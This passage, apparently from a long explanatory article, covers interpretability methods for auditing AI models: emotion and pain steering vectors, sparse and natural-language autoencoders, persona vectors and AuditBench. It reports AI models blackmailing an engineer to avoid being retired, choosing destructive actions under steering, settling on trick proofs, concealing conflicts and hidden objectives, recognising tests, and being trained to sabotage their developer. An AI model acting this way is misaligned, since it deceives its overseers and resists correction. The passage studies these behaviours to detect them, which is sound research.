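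But the pain vector seems to make the model more likely to name the harmful option, whatever the question. When asked which button was better to press and which was worse, the steered model named the harmful one both times on 52% of prompts, so it did not clearly prefer harm. It also did not act like an animal trying to escape pain. When one button offered relief and the other did nothing, it chose relief less often with the vector (56%) than without any steering (86%).

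This study also shows why a handful of random vectors may not be enough. Tagliabue and colleagues later tried 100. On four choices that didn't mention relief, at most five of the 100 matched the pain vector, but 22 did on the original five harmful buttons, which also promised relief. The range of useful strengths was also narrow. At half the usual strength, most choices hardly changed, and at one and a half times the usual strength, they depended on which button came first.

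Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, independently tested the pain direction and found that the model made similar choices. With or without the special training, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photos instead of turning on the lamp in 80–83% of trials with the pain vector and 16–29% with the sadness vector.

Ferrara then asked models what had changed while the vector was active. To test whether models were just reacting to disrupted activations, Ferrara also used random vectors, scaled to alter next-word probabilities as much as the pain vector did. In a third condition, Ferrara gave the model the text it had written under steering, but without the vector, to check whether it could infer the answer from the text alone.

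Qwen2.5-32B didn't name pain in any of 2,880 steered trials. Yet across the models tested, a linear probe could tell pain from sadness with 98–100% accuracy from the activations just before the report. With some extra training, the smaller models learned to report the state correctly on every held-out task. The vector affected which button the model chose but not how the model described its own state. So whether a model uses emotional information depends on which output is tested. The complaints company might find that anger doesn't affect the urgency score but strongly affects the reply to the customer.

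Calling the direction "pain" may overstate what it represents, because the steered text was mostly about guilt, failure and worthlessness, and seldom about bodily pain. Tagliabue and colleagues also found that the direction responded to hostility towards the model but not to a user's suffering. Ferrara confirmed this only in some early and middle layers and found the opposite in late ones.

### Are these "functional emotions"?

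Sofroniew and colleagues found what they call functional emotions, which are patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on those of people experiencing an emotion and produced by the model's representations of emotion concepts. The term does not imply that the model has feelings.

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object that even this goes too far. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, they argue that emotions have two main functions, which are to interpret a situation in light of what matters to the person and to reorganise how the person deals with it. When someone is frightened, for example, their attention narrows, they make decisions faster and their body prepares to act, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude's representations offer some evidence of the first function. But brain studies have not found one consistent pattern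 of activity for each human emotion, so a consistent "fear" vector looks to them more like the meaning of the word "fear" than like fear.

On the second function, Goldenberg and Gross say that the vectors influence the output as any other feature of the context does. In their view, the model's structure stays fixed, its attention doesn't narrow, and the way it weighs information doesn't change lastingly. Sofroniew and colleagues largely agree that there is no lasting change, since their vectors mostly tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the next few words.

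The claim about attention needs more evidence. A model with a fixed structure can still distribute its attention differently, because it computes attention weights from its activations, which steering changes. Claude Mythos Preview's increased deliberation also looks like a change in how the model approaches a task, although perfectionism also increased deliberation. None of these studies measured whether an emotion vector narrows attention or has a lasting effect on later processing.

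The objection to the word "emotion" does not change the experimental results. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, even if the vectors represent only the meanings of emotion words. *Functional Emotion Without Character* likewise describes the evidence as being about emotion concepts rather than complete artificial emotions. That weaker description is enough for an audit, which is meant to find what affects the output.

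Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, raises a problem that matters for an audit, which is that the vectors may represent situations rather than emotions. People in stories are often desperate when they are running out of options, so the "desperate" vector may represent "running out of options", and that may be what leads the model to cheat. In one transcript, Claude Mythos Preview tried to prove something unprovable. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose during the honest attempts and fell when the model settled on a trick, while activation of the "satisfied" vector rose as the model presented an incorrect proof.

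Peiris thinks the situation explains this better than an emotion does, because the model had achieved nothing. But a person who believed the proof was right would also be satisfied, so both explanations fit. Peiris proposes a more informative test, which is to measure the emotion vectors in episodes where the model concealed what it was doing. Anthropic had recorded and analysed such episodes without reporting these vectors. If the vectors stay flat while other features that represent concealment are active, a monitor that tracks only emotions would miss the behaviour.

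### Would the model ever get there by itself?

Steering can put a network into a state that no input would produce. In the two-unit example, adding the anger direction with α = 5 to the calm letter about gas gives activations of about (2.6, 3.8), whereas neither unit exceeds 0.97 for any of the letters. The score may jump, but that is weak evidence of how the network scores real letters. Ablation can cause the same problem if zero is an unusual value.

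This is a practical concern in the pain studies. The vector that Tagliabue and colleagues added was about 60% as long as the model's activations. They also tested 140 conversations in which a user insulted, dismissed or manipulated the model. These activated the pain direction without steering, but the model chose to delete the photos in 0 of 560 choices. They note that a model might still choose something less extreme. So far, the experiments show the effect of adding this vector, but give no evidence that ordinary conversations cause destructive choices through it.

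The case for "desperate" is better. The steering was much weaker, at 5% of the average length of the activations, and Sofroniew and colleagues also tested the model without steering. They wrote six versions of the blackmail scenario and ran each 50 times. The versions that led to more blackmail tended to have more "desperate" activity and less "calm" activity before the model started its reply. The six versions could differ in many other ways, so this supports the causal explanation but doesn't prove it.

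Unsteered transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview provide similar support. Vectors for pleasant emotions were more active before destructive actions than before comparable moments when the model stopped to think, which matches the effect of steering.

Two claims therefore hold despite both the objection to "functional emotions" and the concern about artificial states. First, Claude Sonnet 4.5 encodes emotion concepts in a way that depends on context, as the dose test shows without any steering. Second, changing activations along emotion vectors can change what the model does, including decisions that have nothing to do with emotional language. It is plausible that the "desperate" vector also contributes to such decisions in normal use, but the steering rates don't measure how much. The claim that Claude has emotions in Goldenberg and Gross's sense isn't supported, because no one has shown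 the lasting reorganisation that they require.

The complaints company can avoid much of the uncertainty because it already has matched letters. Instead of choosing a strength, it can take the activations for an angry letter and replace only the part along the anger direction with the value from the calm version:

h′ = h_angry + ((h_calm − h_angry)·v)v

The new value along v then comes from a real letter. If the urgency score falls most of the way to the calm letter's score, the classifier uses that direction at strengths that occur in practice.

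## How can one find a cue that nobody thought to look for?

The complaints company tested its classifier for anger because it already suspected that anger affected the scores. People have to write the angry letters for a paired input test or mark them for a probe. If the classifier also gives lower scores to customers who apologise for writing, neither method will reveal this until somebody thinks to test for apologies. Other methods use the model or its training data to find candidate cues, which people then have to check.

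### Mapping what mattered in the input

An attribution map scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It works backwards through the model and divides the output among the inputs, so that

R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x).

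Here f(x) is the output, such as the score for "horse", and each R is one pixel's share of that output. Colouring the pixels by their shares produces a heatmap.

The researchers compared two image classifiers, a neural network and one using an older technique, that both scored very well on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. For a horse picture, the neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's heatmap highlighted the lower left corner, where a tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. When the researchers cut the tag out, the older classifier became much less confident, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer switched from "car" to "horse".

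Inspecting thousands of heatmaps by hand is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had a program group them by similarity. It found four groups among the horse pictures. One group's heatmaps highlighted horses and riders, another's highlighted hurdles and other riding scenery, and the other two highlighted source tags, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. The grouping also revealed that the neural network recognised some aeroplanes by the strips of padding added to make every picture square, which were mostly plain blue in aeroplane pictures. People had missed this cue when they looked through the network's heatmaps. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

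Heatmaps are less useful for emotional cues because they show where a cue is but not what it is. A highlighted mouth could mean that a face classifier relies on smiles, lipstick or beards. In the complaint "the heater has failed again", a heatmap might highlight "again", which conveys both annoyance and the fact that the heater has failed before. Some newer methods therefore apply attribution to features inside the model, which can represent something more specific than a location.

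### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches a model's activations for such features. Because of superposition, a single unit often responds to several concepts. The autoencoder rewrites the activations using many more features than there are units, but with only a few of them active at a time. In the basic version that *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes, an encoder turns the activations h into a list of feature activities z, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from that list:

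z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_d is a direction in the activations that belongs to one feature. Training adjusts both sets of weights to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_k).

The first term penalises errors in the reconstructed activations, and the second penalises feature activity, which pushes most features to zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. The loss has no term for anger, urgency or any other concept.

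Suppose the company trains an autoencoder on the two-unit network that represents anger, gas leaks and refunds, and the autoencoder finds exactly those three directions. For simplicity, its encoder uses the same directions and has no constants. The features then have these activities:

| Letter | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry, about neither | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Calm, about a gas leak | 0 | 1 | 0 |
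| Calm, about a refund | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Angry, about a gas leak | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The company doesn't yet know what the features represent. It compares the letters on which feature 1 is most active with letters on which the feature is inactive, and names the feature "angry wording". When there are thousands of features, a language model usually does the comparing and naming. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a language model to name a feature from its direction, without any example texts.

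Next, the company ranks the features by their effect on the urgency score. If the last layer uses only unit 2, increasing a feature's activity by 1 changes the score by the second number in that feature's direction. The change is −0.97 for refunds, +0.71 for angry wording and +0.26 for gas leaks. The company expected refunds to lower the score and gas leaks to raise it, but it didn't expect angry wording to raise it more than gas leaks do. In a deep network, the company would instead ablate one feature at a time and measure how much the score changes.

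The last row of the table also shows a weakness. The autoencoder finds the right two concepts but at half strength, so it rebuilds the activations at half their length. Removing feature 1 from the angry letter about gas lowers the letter's score only from 0.97 to 0.61, while the calm version scores 0.26. The ranking therefore finds a real cue but underestimates its effect on this letter by half.

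### Tone and warmth in human feedback

The same technique can reveal what people reward before anyone trains a model on their choices. In *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues applied it to seven datasets of people's choices between answers. They subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's in each pair, then trained one autoencoder on all the differences. The autoencoder had only 32 features, about four of which were active for each pair.

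A language model named each feature after seeing five pairs in which the feature was highly active. Another model then used only the name to judge which answer in a new pair had more of the feature. The researchers kept the name if these judgements correlated with the feature's activity on 300 new pairs. Finally, they estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant.

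Several features concern tone or emotional support. HH-RLHF contains comparisons of chatbot answers, many of which respond to harmful requests. In PRISM and Community Alignment, people talked with chatbots about their values. The Reddit data come from forum replies.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity | +14 | 11% |
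| HH-RLHF | Avoids expressing emotions or moral judgements | −5 | 11% |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 | 10% |
| PRISM | General emotional support instead of practical advice | +7 | 11% |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic, without social criticism | +12 | 10% |
| Community Alignment | Focuses on emotions, empathy and mental well-being | −5 | 10% |
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of concrete guidance | +10 | 18% |

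A developer who mixed these datasets would be training on conflicting signals about warmth. The datasets also conflict on agreement with the user. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users favoured answers with a critical stance, while the Community Alignment raters disliked them. The names also cover several properties each, so the Reddit result may reflect a liking for anecdotes more than for encouragement.

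A feature's name can also suggest the wrong explanation. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The researchers read the pairs and found that the sustainability advice was usually irrelevant. For example, a user who wanted elegant outfits for a formal event got a lecture about renting clothes. A reward model trained on these choices might learn to penalise sustainability even where it is relevant.

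The largest effect in LMArena, a dataset of votes by users of a chatbot comparison site, was a 31-point penalty for refusing a request. The refused requests were often for sexual or violent material. Movva and colleagues reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other abilities did not get noticeably worse.

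*Preference Instability in Reward Models* tests reward models that have learned from such choices. The researchers added a sentence of praise to the worse of two answers ("This response is helpful and safe for general users") and a warning to the better one. They tried up to five such pairs of sentences on each comparison. On one dataset of harmful requests, this reversed 36% of the correct preferences of a leading reward model based on Llama and 76% of those of Beaver-7B, which had been through safety training. The added sentences did not change the substance of either answer, so the models were responding to the praise and warnings themselves.

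The researchers then looked for features that became more active when they added the sentences or made other small changes. A classifier using these features distinguished altered pairs from unaltered ones with 93.9% accuracy in the Llama model, compared with 68.9% using the raw activations. Its accuracy fell to 83.1% when the praise and warnings were reworded, so it had relied partly on the original wording.

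Suppressing the 200 most affected features restored only 25.2% of the reversed preferences, and it spoiled 16.1% of the preferences on unaltered pairs. A correction that learned a separate weight for every feature restored 81.3% and spoiled 3.9%. The features that react most to praise evidently explain only part of why the model rewards it. Selecting features by how much they react also can't show whether they represent praise, safety vocabulary or something else in the added sentences.

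### How far can one trust the features?

Training an autoencoder starts from random weights, and different sets of features can rebuild the same activations about equally well. A second run may therefore split the "angry wording" feature into "sarcasm" and "threats to leave", or not produce it at all. The company should train several autoencoders and rely more on features that recur.

The size of the autoencoder's dictionary matters too. The blog post *Emotion Bias in Vision-Language Models* describes the feature most closely linked to "esteem" in a model that represents images. In a large autoencoder, this feature responded mainly to pictures of male political leaders. In a smaller one, the corresponding feature still responded to groups of men, but mostly to characters from film and television. Either result suggests a bias worth testing, but the cue a developer tested for would depend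 on which result they had seen.

No dictionary rebuilds the activations perfectly, and the missing part may contain the cue. The Kempner Institute's *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces* reports that sparse autoencoders balance accuracy and sparsity better than other ways of learning a dictionary. That is a reason to prefer them, but a small overall error doesn't guarantee that the features include a rare cue. In Movva and colleagues' study, the features captured on average 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. On HH-RLHF they captured only 30%, so most of what predicted people's choices there was missing from the list.

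Simple methods sometimes work just as well. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained an autoencoder on 1,000 pieces of reasoning that had earned a high reward and 1,000 that had earned a low one. A selected group of its 16,384 features separated the two classes cleanly. But a classifier that only counted words and phrases also separated them, with an AUC of 0.75 on new texts. Length, a properly closed reasoning section and a boxed final answer alone gave an AUC of about 0.70. A boxed answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward examples and 69% of the low-reward ones.

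Nagilla and colleagues concluded that their features mostly showed whether the answer was complete, not whether the reasoning was good. The clean separation was also partly circular, because they had selected the features that best separated these same examples. Their study was small and used single training runs, but the complaints company could easily make the same mistake. It should check whether counts of exclamation marks and insults predict the urgency score as well as its "angry wording" feature does.

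The simpler method doesn't always do better. Movva and colleagues also asked a language model to propose principles behind people's choices. Of the top 50 candidate principles from each method, 43 from the autoencoders significantly predicted the choices, compared with 28 from the language model. The language model also missed the preference for unsafe answers in LMArena.

### Describing activations in words

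A sparse autoencoder can only describe an activation with the features in its dictionary. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced a method that uses ordinary English instead, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). They trained two copies of a language model. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it, and the reconstructor is trained to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the description leaves out something important, the rebuilt activation should be less accurate.

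An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation as input, so the researchers started with supervised training. They cut off texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at each point. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries.

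Reinforcement learning then improved both the verbalizer and the reconstructor. For each activation h, the verbalizer wrote one or more descriptions, and each received a reward of −‖h − ĥ‖², where ĥ is the activation rebuilt from that description. As in chatbot training, a penalty also discouraged the verbalizer from moving far from its starting model. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learned to rebuild activations from the new descriptions.

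The researchers measured success by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activations)/(error of always guessing the average activation).

If guessing the average activation gives a mean squared error of 0.50 and the rebuilt activations give 0.15, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. FVE was typically 0.3–0.4 after the supervised stage and reached 0.6–0.8 with reinforcement learning.

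A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the description is accurate, because the two networks could learn a code that doesn't depend on what the words mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information was in the meaning of the words. In early experiments without the supervised stage, some verbalizers produced garbled text even as the FVE rose.

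The researchers also ran five tests in which they knew what information the activations should contain. The descriptions became more informative during training for all three Claude models. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test for Claude Opus 4.6. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they show that the method improves with training but don't show that it beats reading the input.

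### What the descriptions revealed about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release provides the most useful example for finding unexpected cues. Early versions sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian after the user mentioned vodka. It still did so when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", and the descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, so this obvious candidate was probably not the cue.

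They examined five conversations, in each of which the model switched to a different language. In all five, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned that language well before the model used it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that somebody had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. This would have taught the model to look for subtle signs of a user's "real" language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

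In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how features from a sparse autoencoder affect an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the problem, and it influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

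The descriptions also mentioned things that the model's own text left out. In another version of the blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer who was going to retire it, and its reasoning never mentioned a possible test. Yet one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined 16 sets of test tasks and counted a conversation if any of 50 randomly chosen descriptions referred to being evaluated. They counted more than 5% of conversations in ten of the 16 sets, including seven where the model never mentioned a test. Only two of 50 real coding sessions were counted, and both were about designing evaluations.

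These cases concern languages, sums and tests, not emotions, but the same method could be useful when a model represents a customer's distress without mentioning it in the reply.

### Errors in the descriptions

Many specific claims in the descriptions are false. For an input about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring words were also more likely to be true. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training.

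All these checks compared the descriptions with the input text, so they can't show how often claims about the model's own processing are true, which is what an auditor most wants to know. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) suggests that errors in the descriptions may partly come from the describing model's tendency, as a language model, to add plausible details.

Invented details are a particular problem for emotion. Suppose a customer calmly reports a third missed delivery, and the classifier's activations encode only the number three and the delivery. The verbalizer may still write "frustrated customer", because people in that situation usually are. A probe is simpler and less able to add details that the activations don't encode. The company could train one on calm and angry letters about the same missed deliveries to check whether the activations encode frustration.

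The method also requires a lot of computation. Reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every word of a long conversation is impractical. A cue can therefore be missed because nobody requested a description at the right word.

### Comparing a model before and after training

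If a model's behaviour has changed, a developer can look for what training changed inside it. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, do this for traits such as flattery. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a description of the trait in words. Like an emotion vector, a persona vector is a difference of means, here between answers that show the trait and answers that don't. It represents how the model behaves rather than what a text is about.

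To check whether training has made a model more flattering, the developer gives both versions the same prompts and computes

shift = (h̄_after − h̄_before)·v,

where h̄ is the average activation and v is the persona vector. A positive shift suggests that the new version has moved towards flattery. The developer can also suppress the trait by steering away from it.

Chen and colleagues also proposed using persona vectors to flag data before training. Suppose the complaints company wants to train its chatbot on 10,000 old replies. It runs each reply through the chatbot and measures the activations along the flattery vector, then does the same for the reply the chatbot would have written to the same letter. If the old replies average 3.1 and the chatbot's own average 1.9, training on the old replies will probably make the chatbot more flattering. The company can then read or remove the replies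 with the largest differences. It compares the two sets because some letters call for a warm answer, and the chatbot's own replies to those letters may already score just as high.

Someone still has to name a trait before finding its persona vector. One remedy is to check many traits at once. The textbook describes a study that used ten vectors, one for each end of the five main dimensions psychologists use to describe personality. But even a long list of traits can leave out the one that changed.

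Natural language autoencoders can avoid this limitation by describing the change itself. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and had a verbalizer describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models, and training the verbalizer further on such differences improved the results on models not used in that training. A single hidden word is a much clearer target than a slight tendency to give in to angry customers, so it is uncertain how well this method would work for emotional cues.

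### Confirming a proposed cue

A search through thousands of features will produce some false leads by chance. If the company tests 16,384 features unrelated to urgency at the usual 5% level, about 819 will appear related to it. The company can divide the threshold by the number of features, which gives about 0.000003, or test the best candidates on letters not used in the search. Movva and colleagues divided the threshold in this way for their much shorter lists.

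The company then has to change the proposed cue and see whether the output changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the Ferrari. With a natural language autoencoder, it can edit the description of the model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 instructions that indicated even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, rebuilt the activations from the original and edited versions, and added the difference to the model's activations at one point in the instructions. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than when they added a random vector. This suggests that the descriptions had captured something the model used. However, the original behaviour was fragile and seemed to disappear when the researchers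 used Claude's public interface.

Changing the input can also show that a feature has the wrong name. Suppose the company finds a feature that lowers the urgency score and is most active on letters such as "Sorry to bother you, I've turned the heater off for now." It names the feature "apologetic tone". But this letter also mentions a temporary fix, so the company writes one version with only the apology and another with only the fix. If the apology lowers the score by 1 point and the fix lowers it by 8, the classifier is mainly responding to the fix, which the company may well want it to do.

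## If an audit finds nothing, how much does that show?

Suppose the complaints company audits its classifier and finds no emotional cue. To judge whether it's more likely that there is no cue or that the audit missed one, the company needs to know the audit's detection rate (the share of existing cues it finds) and its false alarm rate (the share of cue-free models in which it reports a cue).

Researchers can't measure either rate on ordinary models, because nobody has a complete list of the cues those models use. Instead, they plant a behaviour in a model through extra training, then test whether people or programs that haven't been told what it is can find it. Such a model is called a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study. In an early test, Anthropic gave four teams of researchers a model with a hidden objective, and three found it. But a test on one model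 doesn't show how often those teams would find other hidden behaviours.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B. For each behaviour, they trained two copies on conversations that showed it and two on invented documents that described it. They also trained every copy not to admit its behaviour, using a more effective method for one copy in each pair.

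Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was the investigator. It could always talk to the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the behaviour, and another language model judged whether any was right. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. This tool had a second language model write the beginnings of up to 100 texts, which the model under investigation then continued outside the usual chat format. With it, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, but the tool helped much less with models trained on conversations. The format probably explains the difference, since continuing a document resembles the training that planted the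 behaviour in the document-trained models.

Tools that read or change activations had mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models with the weaker training against admitting to problems. They made almost no difference on the equivalent conversation-trained models, and they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall, but on one model whose answers were sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the success rate from 1 in 16 runs to 8 in 16. Steering models towards honesty reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to problems they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

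Two of the easiest behaviours to find were emotional. Some models always flattered the user, and others tried to build an emotional bond. The investigator reliably found both through conversation alone, because they appeared in ordinary replies and could be detected without the models' having to report them.

Emotional behaviour that depends on the situation can be much harder to find. Some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. Conversation rarely revealed this, and none of the internal tools helped. But the investigator found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of these models by using a tool that made them write the user's messages. The models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator the idea of comparing different kinds of users.

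In another group of models, enthusiasm grew as a conversation went on. One tool supplied summaries of test conversations that described this directly, but the investigator mistook the enthusiasm for sycophancy. An audit can therefore miss a behaviour even after finding evidence of it, if the investigator misinterprets that evidence.

A chatbot that flatters only angry customers would be more like the models that favoured Anthropic's researchers than like those that flattered everyone. But none of the 14 behaviours was a reaction to the user's mood, so AuditBench gives no detection rate for emotional cues. The scoring also didn't penalise nine wrong guesses if the tenth was right, and the investigator had no option to report that it had found nothing, so the results don't include a false alarm rate either.

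### How far does a clean result lower the odds?

Suppose the company thinks there is a 20% chance that its classifier uses a hidden emotional cue. Its audit would find such a cue 58% of the time, like the best tool in AuditBench, and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 classifiers like this one, 200 would have a cue. The audit would find 116 of these and miss 84, and it would correctly pass the 800 without a cue. In total, 884 classifiers would pass, 84 of them with a hidden cue:

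P(cue | clean audit) = (0.20 × 0.42)/(0.20 × 0.42 + 0.80 × 1) = 9.5%.

A clean audit therefore cuts the chance by about half. This result depends heavily on the detection rate used, and AuditBench reports several.

| Detection rate | Where it comes from | Chance of a cue after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 22.2% | Average of all tools on the hardest group of models | 16.3% |
| 35.5% | Conversation alone, all models | 13.9% |
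| 58.0% | Best tool, all models | 9.5% |
| 86.6% | Best tool on the easiest group of models | 3.2% |

A second clean audit would lower the 9.5% to 4.2% if its misses were independent of the first audit's. They probably aren't, because some cues are harder to find than others. The AuditBench investigator, using conversation alone, found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but found scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs on the model mentioned above. In the extreme case, an audit always finds 58% of cues and never finds the rest, so repeating it adds nothing. The company would do better to use a different method the second time.

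A clean paired input test has limits too. Suppose the company picks 300 letters at random, writes a calm and an angry version of each, and gets the same decision for both versions every time. If anger changes the decision for a share p of all letters, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)^300.

If the true rate of wrong decisions is 1%, the chance that the audit finds none is 4.9%. The company can be about 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1%, but it can't conclude that the rate is zero. If it receives 5,000 complaints a day, a rate of 1% means 50 wrong decisions a day. When an audit finds nothing, the 95% upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of independent tests.

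The 300 tests are independent only if the letters are. If somebody produced the letters by changing the names and dates in 60 templates, the company has closer to 60 independent tests, and the rate could be about 5%. The letters must also resemble the ones the company receives, since 300 letters about refunds can't rule out an effect on letters about gas leaks.

False alarms weaken a clean result slightly and a positive result much more. If the audit in the first example raised a false alarm for 20% of the classifiers without a cue, a classifier with a clean result would still have an 11.6% chance of having a cue, and only 42% of the flagged classifiers would have one.

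To measure false alarms, researchers have to audit harmless models as well. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of two harmless models and three trained to sabotage Anthropic's work without concealing it. An automated agent tested all five, and a human auditor then had two hours to examine the results. The auditor classified all five correctly. But with only two harmless models, the formula above gives an auditor with a false alarm rate of 78% a 5% chance of raising no false alarms.

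The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its records of individual conversations contained clear evidence against the other two, but it got lost among thousands of conversations. The human auditor found it by reading the conversations with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. The complaints company should likewise read the letters with the largest changes in score.

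### Explanations and unsuspected cues

In the early 2020s, developers commonly looked for shortcuts with explanation methods such as heatmaps. This had worked for the source tag in the horse pictures. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it worked for people who didn't know what to look for.

Researchers planted cues in the training images of image classifiers. In one case, they added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to estimate age group from the bones. Other cues were a striped pattern and a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the cue to other images made it give the associated answer more than 85% of the time, so they knew that each faulty model relied on its cue.

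When an X-ray contained the tag, heatmaps from the faulty model usually highlighted it. But a developer who doesn't suspect the tag may inspect only X-rays without one, and their heatmaps can't reveal it. Heatmaps from models that ignored the tag also highlighted it, which would cause false alarms. The blurred background was the hardest cue to detect, and the heatmaps didn't reliably reveal it even when the researchers knew it was there. An angry tone is probably more like the blur than the tag, because it can affect a whole letter.

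Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned only some participants about possible misleading cues. Participants saw either no explanation or one of three kinds: heatmaps, scores for how much named concepts affected the answer, or the training images that had influenced the answer most. The table gives the median rating of the faulty models.

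| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but only those who had both a warning and concept scores tended to reject the faulty models. Someone has to name a concept before it can be scored, so concept scores are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for forming one.

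Later work is more encouraging about some methods. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare explanation methods when the cue is unknown and argues that some may be effective. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) turned explanations of individual recordings into a short list of words. They silenced parts of each recording to find the moments that most affected the classifier's output. Six audio models described those moments, and a language model looked for descriptions that recurred across 30 recordings.

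The method was tested on classifiers trained with misleading background sounds. Four had learned to rely on those sounds, and the method exposed three of them. For example, one classifier recognised applause partly by the laughter that accompanied it, and the method listed "laughter" among its concepts. For the classifier it missed, which used wind to recognise birds, it listed only "continuous sound". A fifth classifier did not rely on its background sound, a clock, and the method correctly listed no clock. These results are promising, but finding three out of four is compatible with a detection rate from about 30% to 95%.

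In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, Delzer and Bender (2026) retested the automatic grouping of heatmaps that Lapuschkin and colleagues had used to find the source tags. They used small image datasets in which exceptions to the misleading correlation were very rare. The grouping worked poorly with complex features and with the tiny groups of exceptions. The complaints company could face the same problem, because calm letters about serious faults may be both rare and hard to recognise.

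### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

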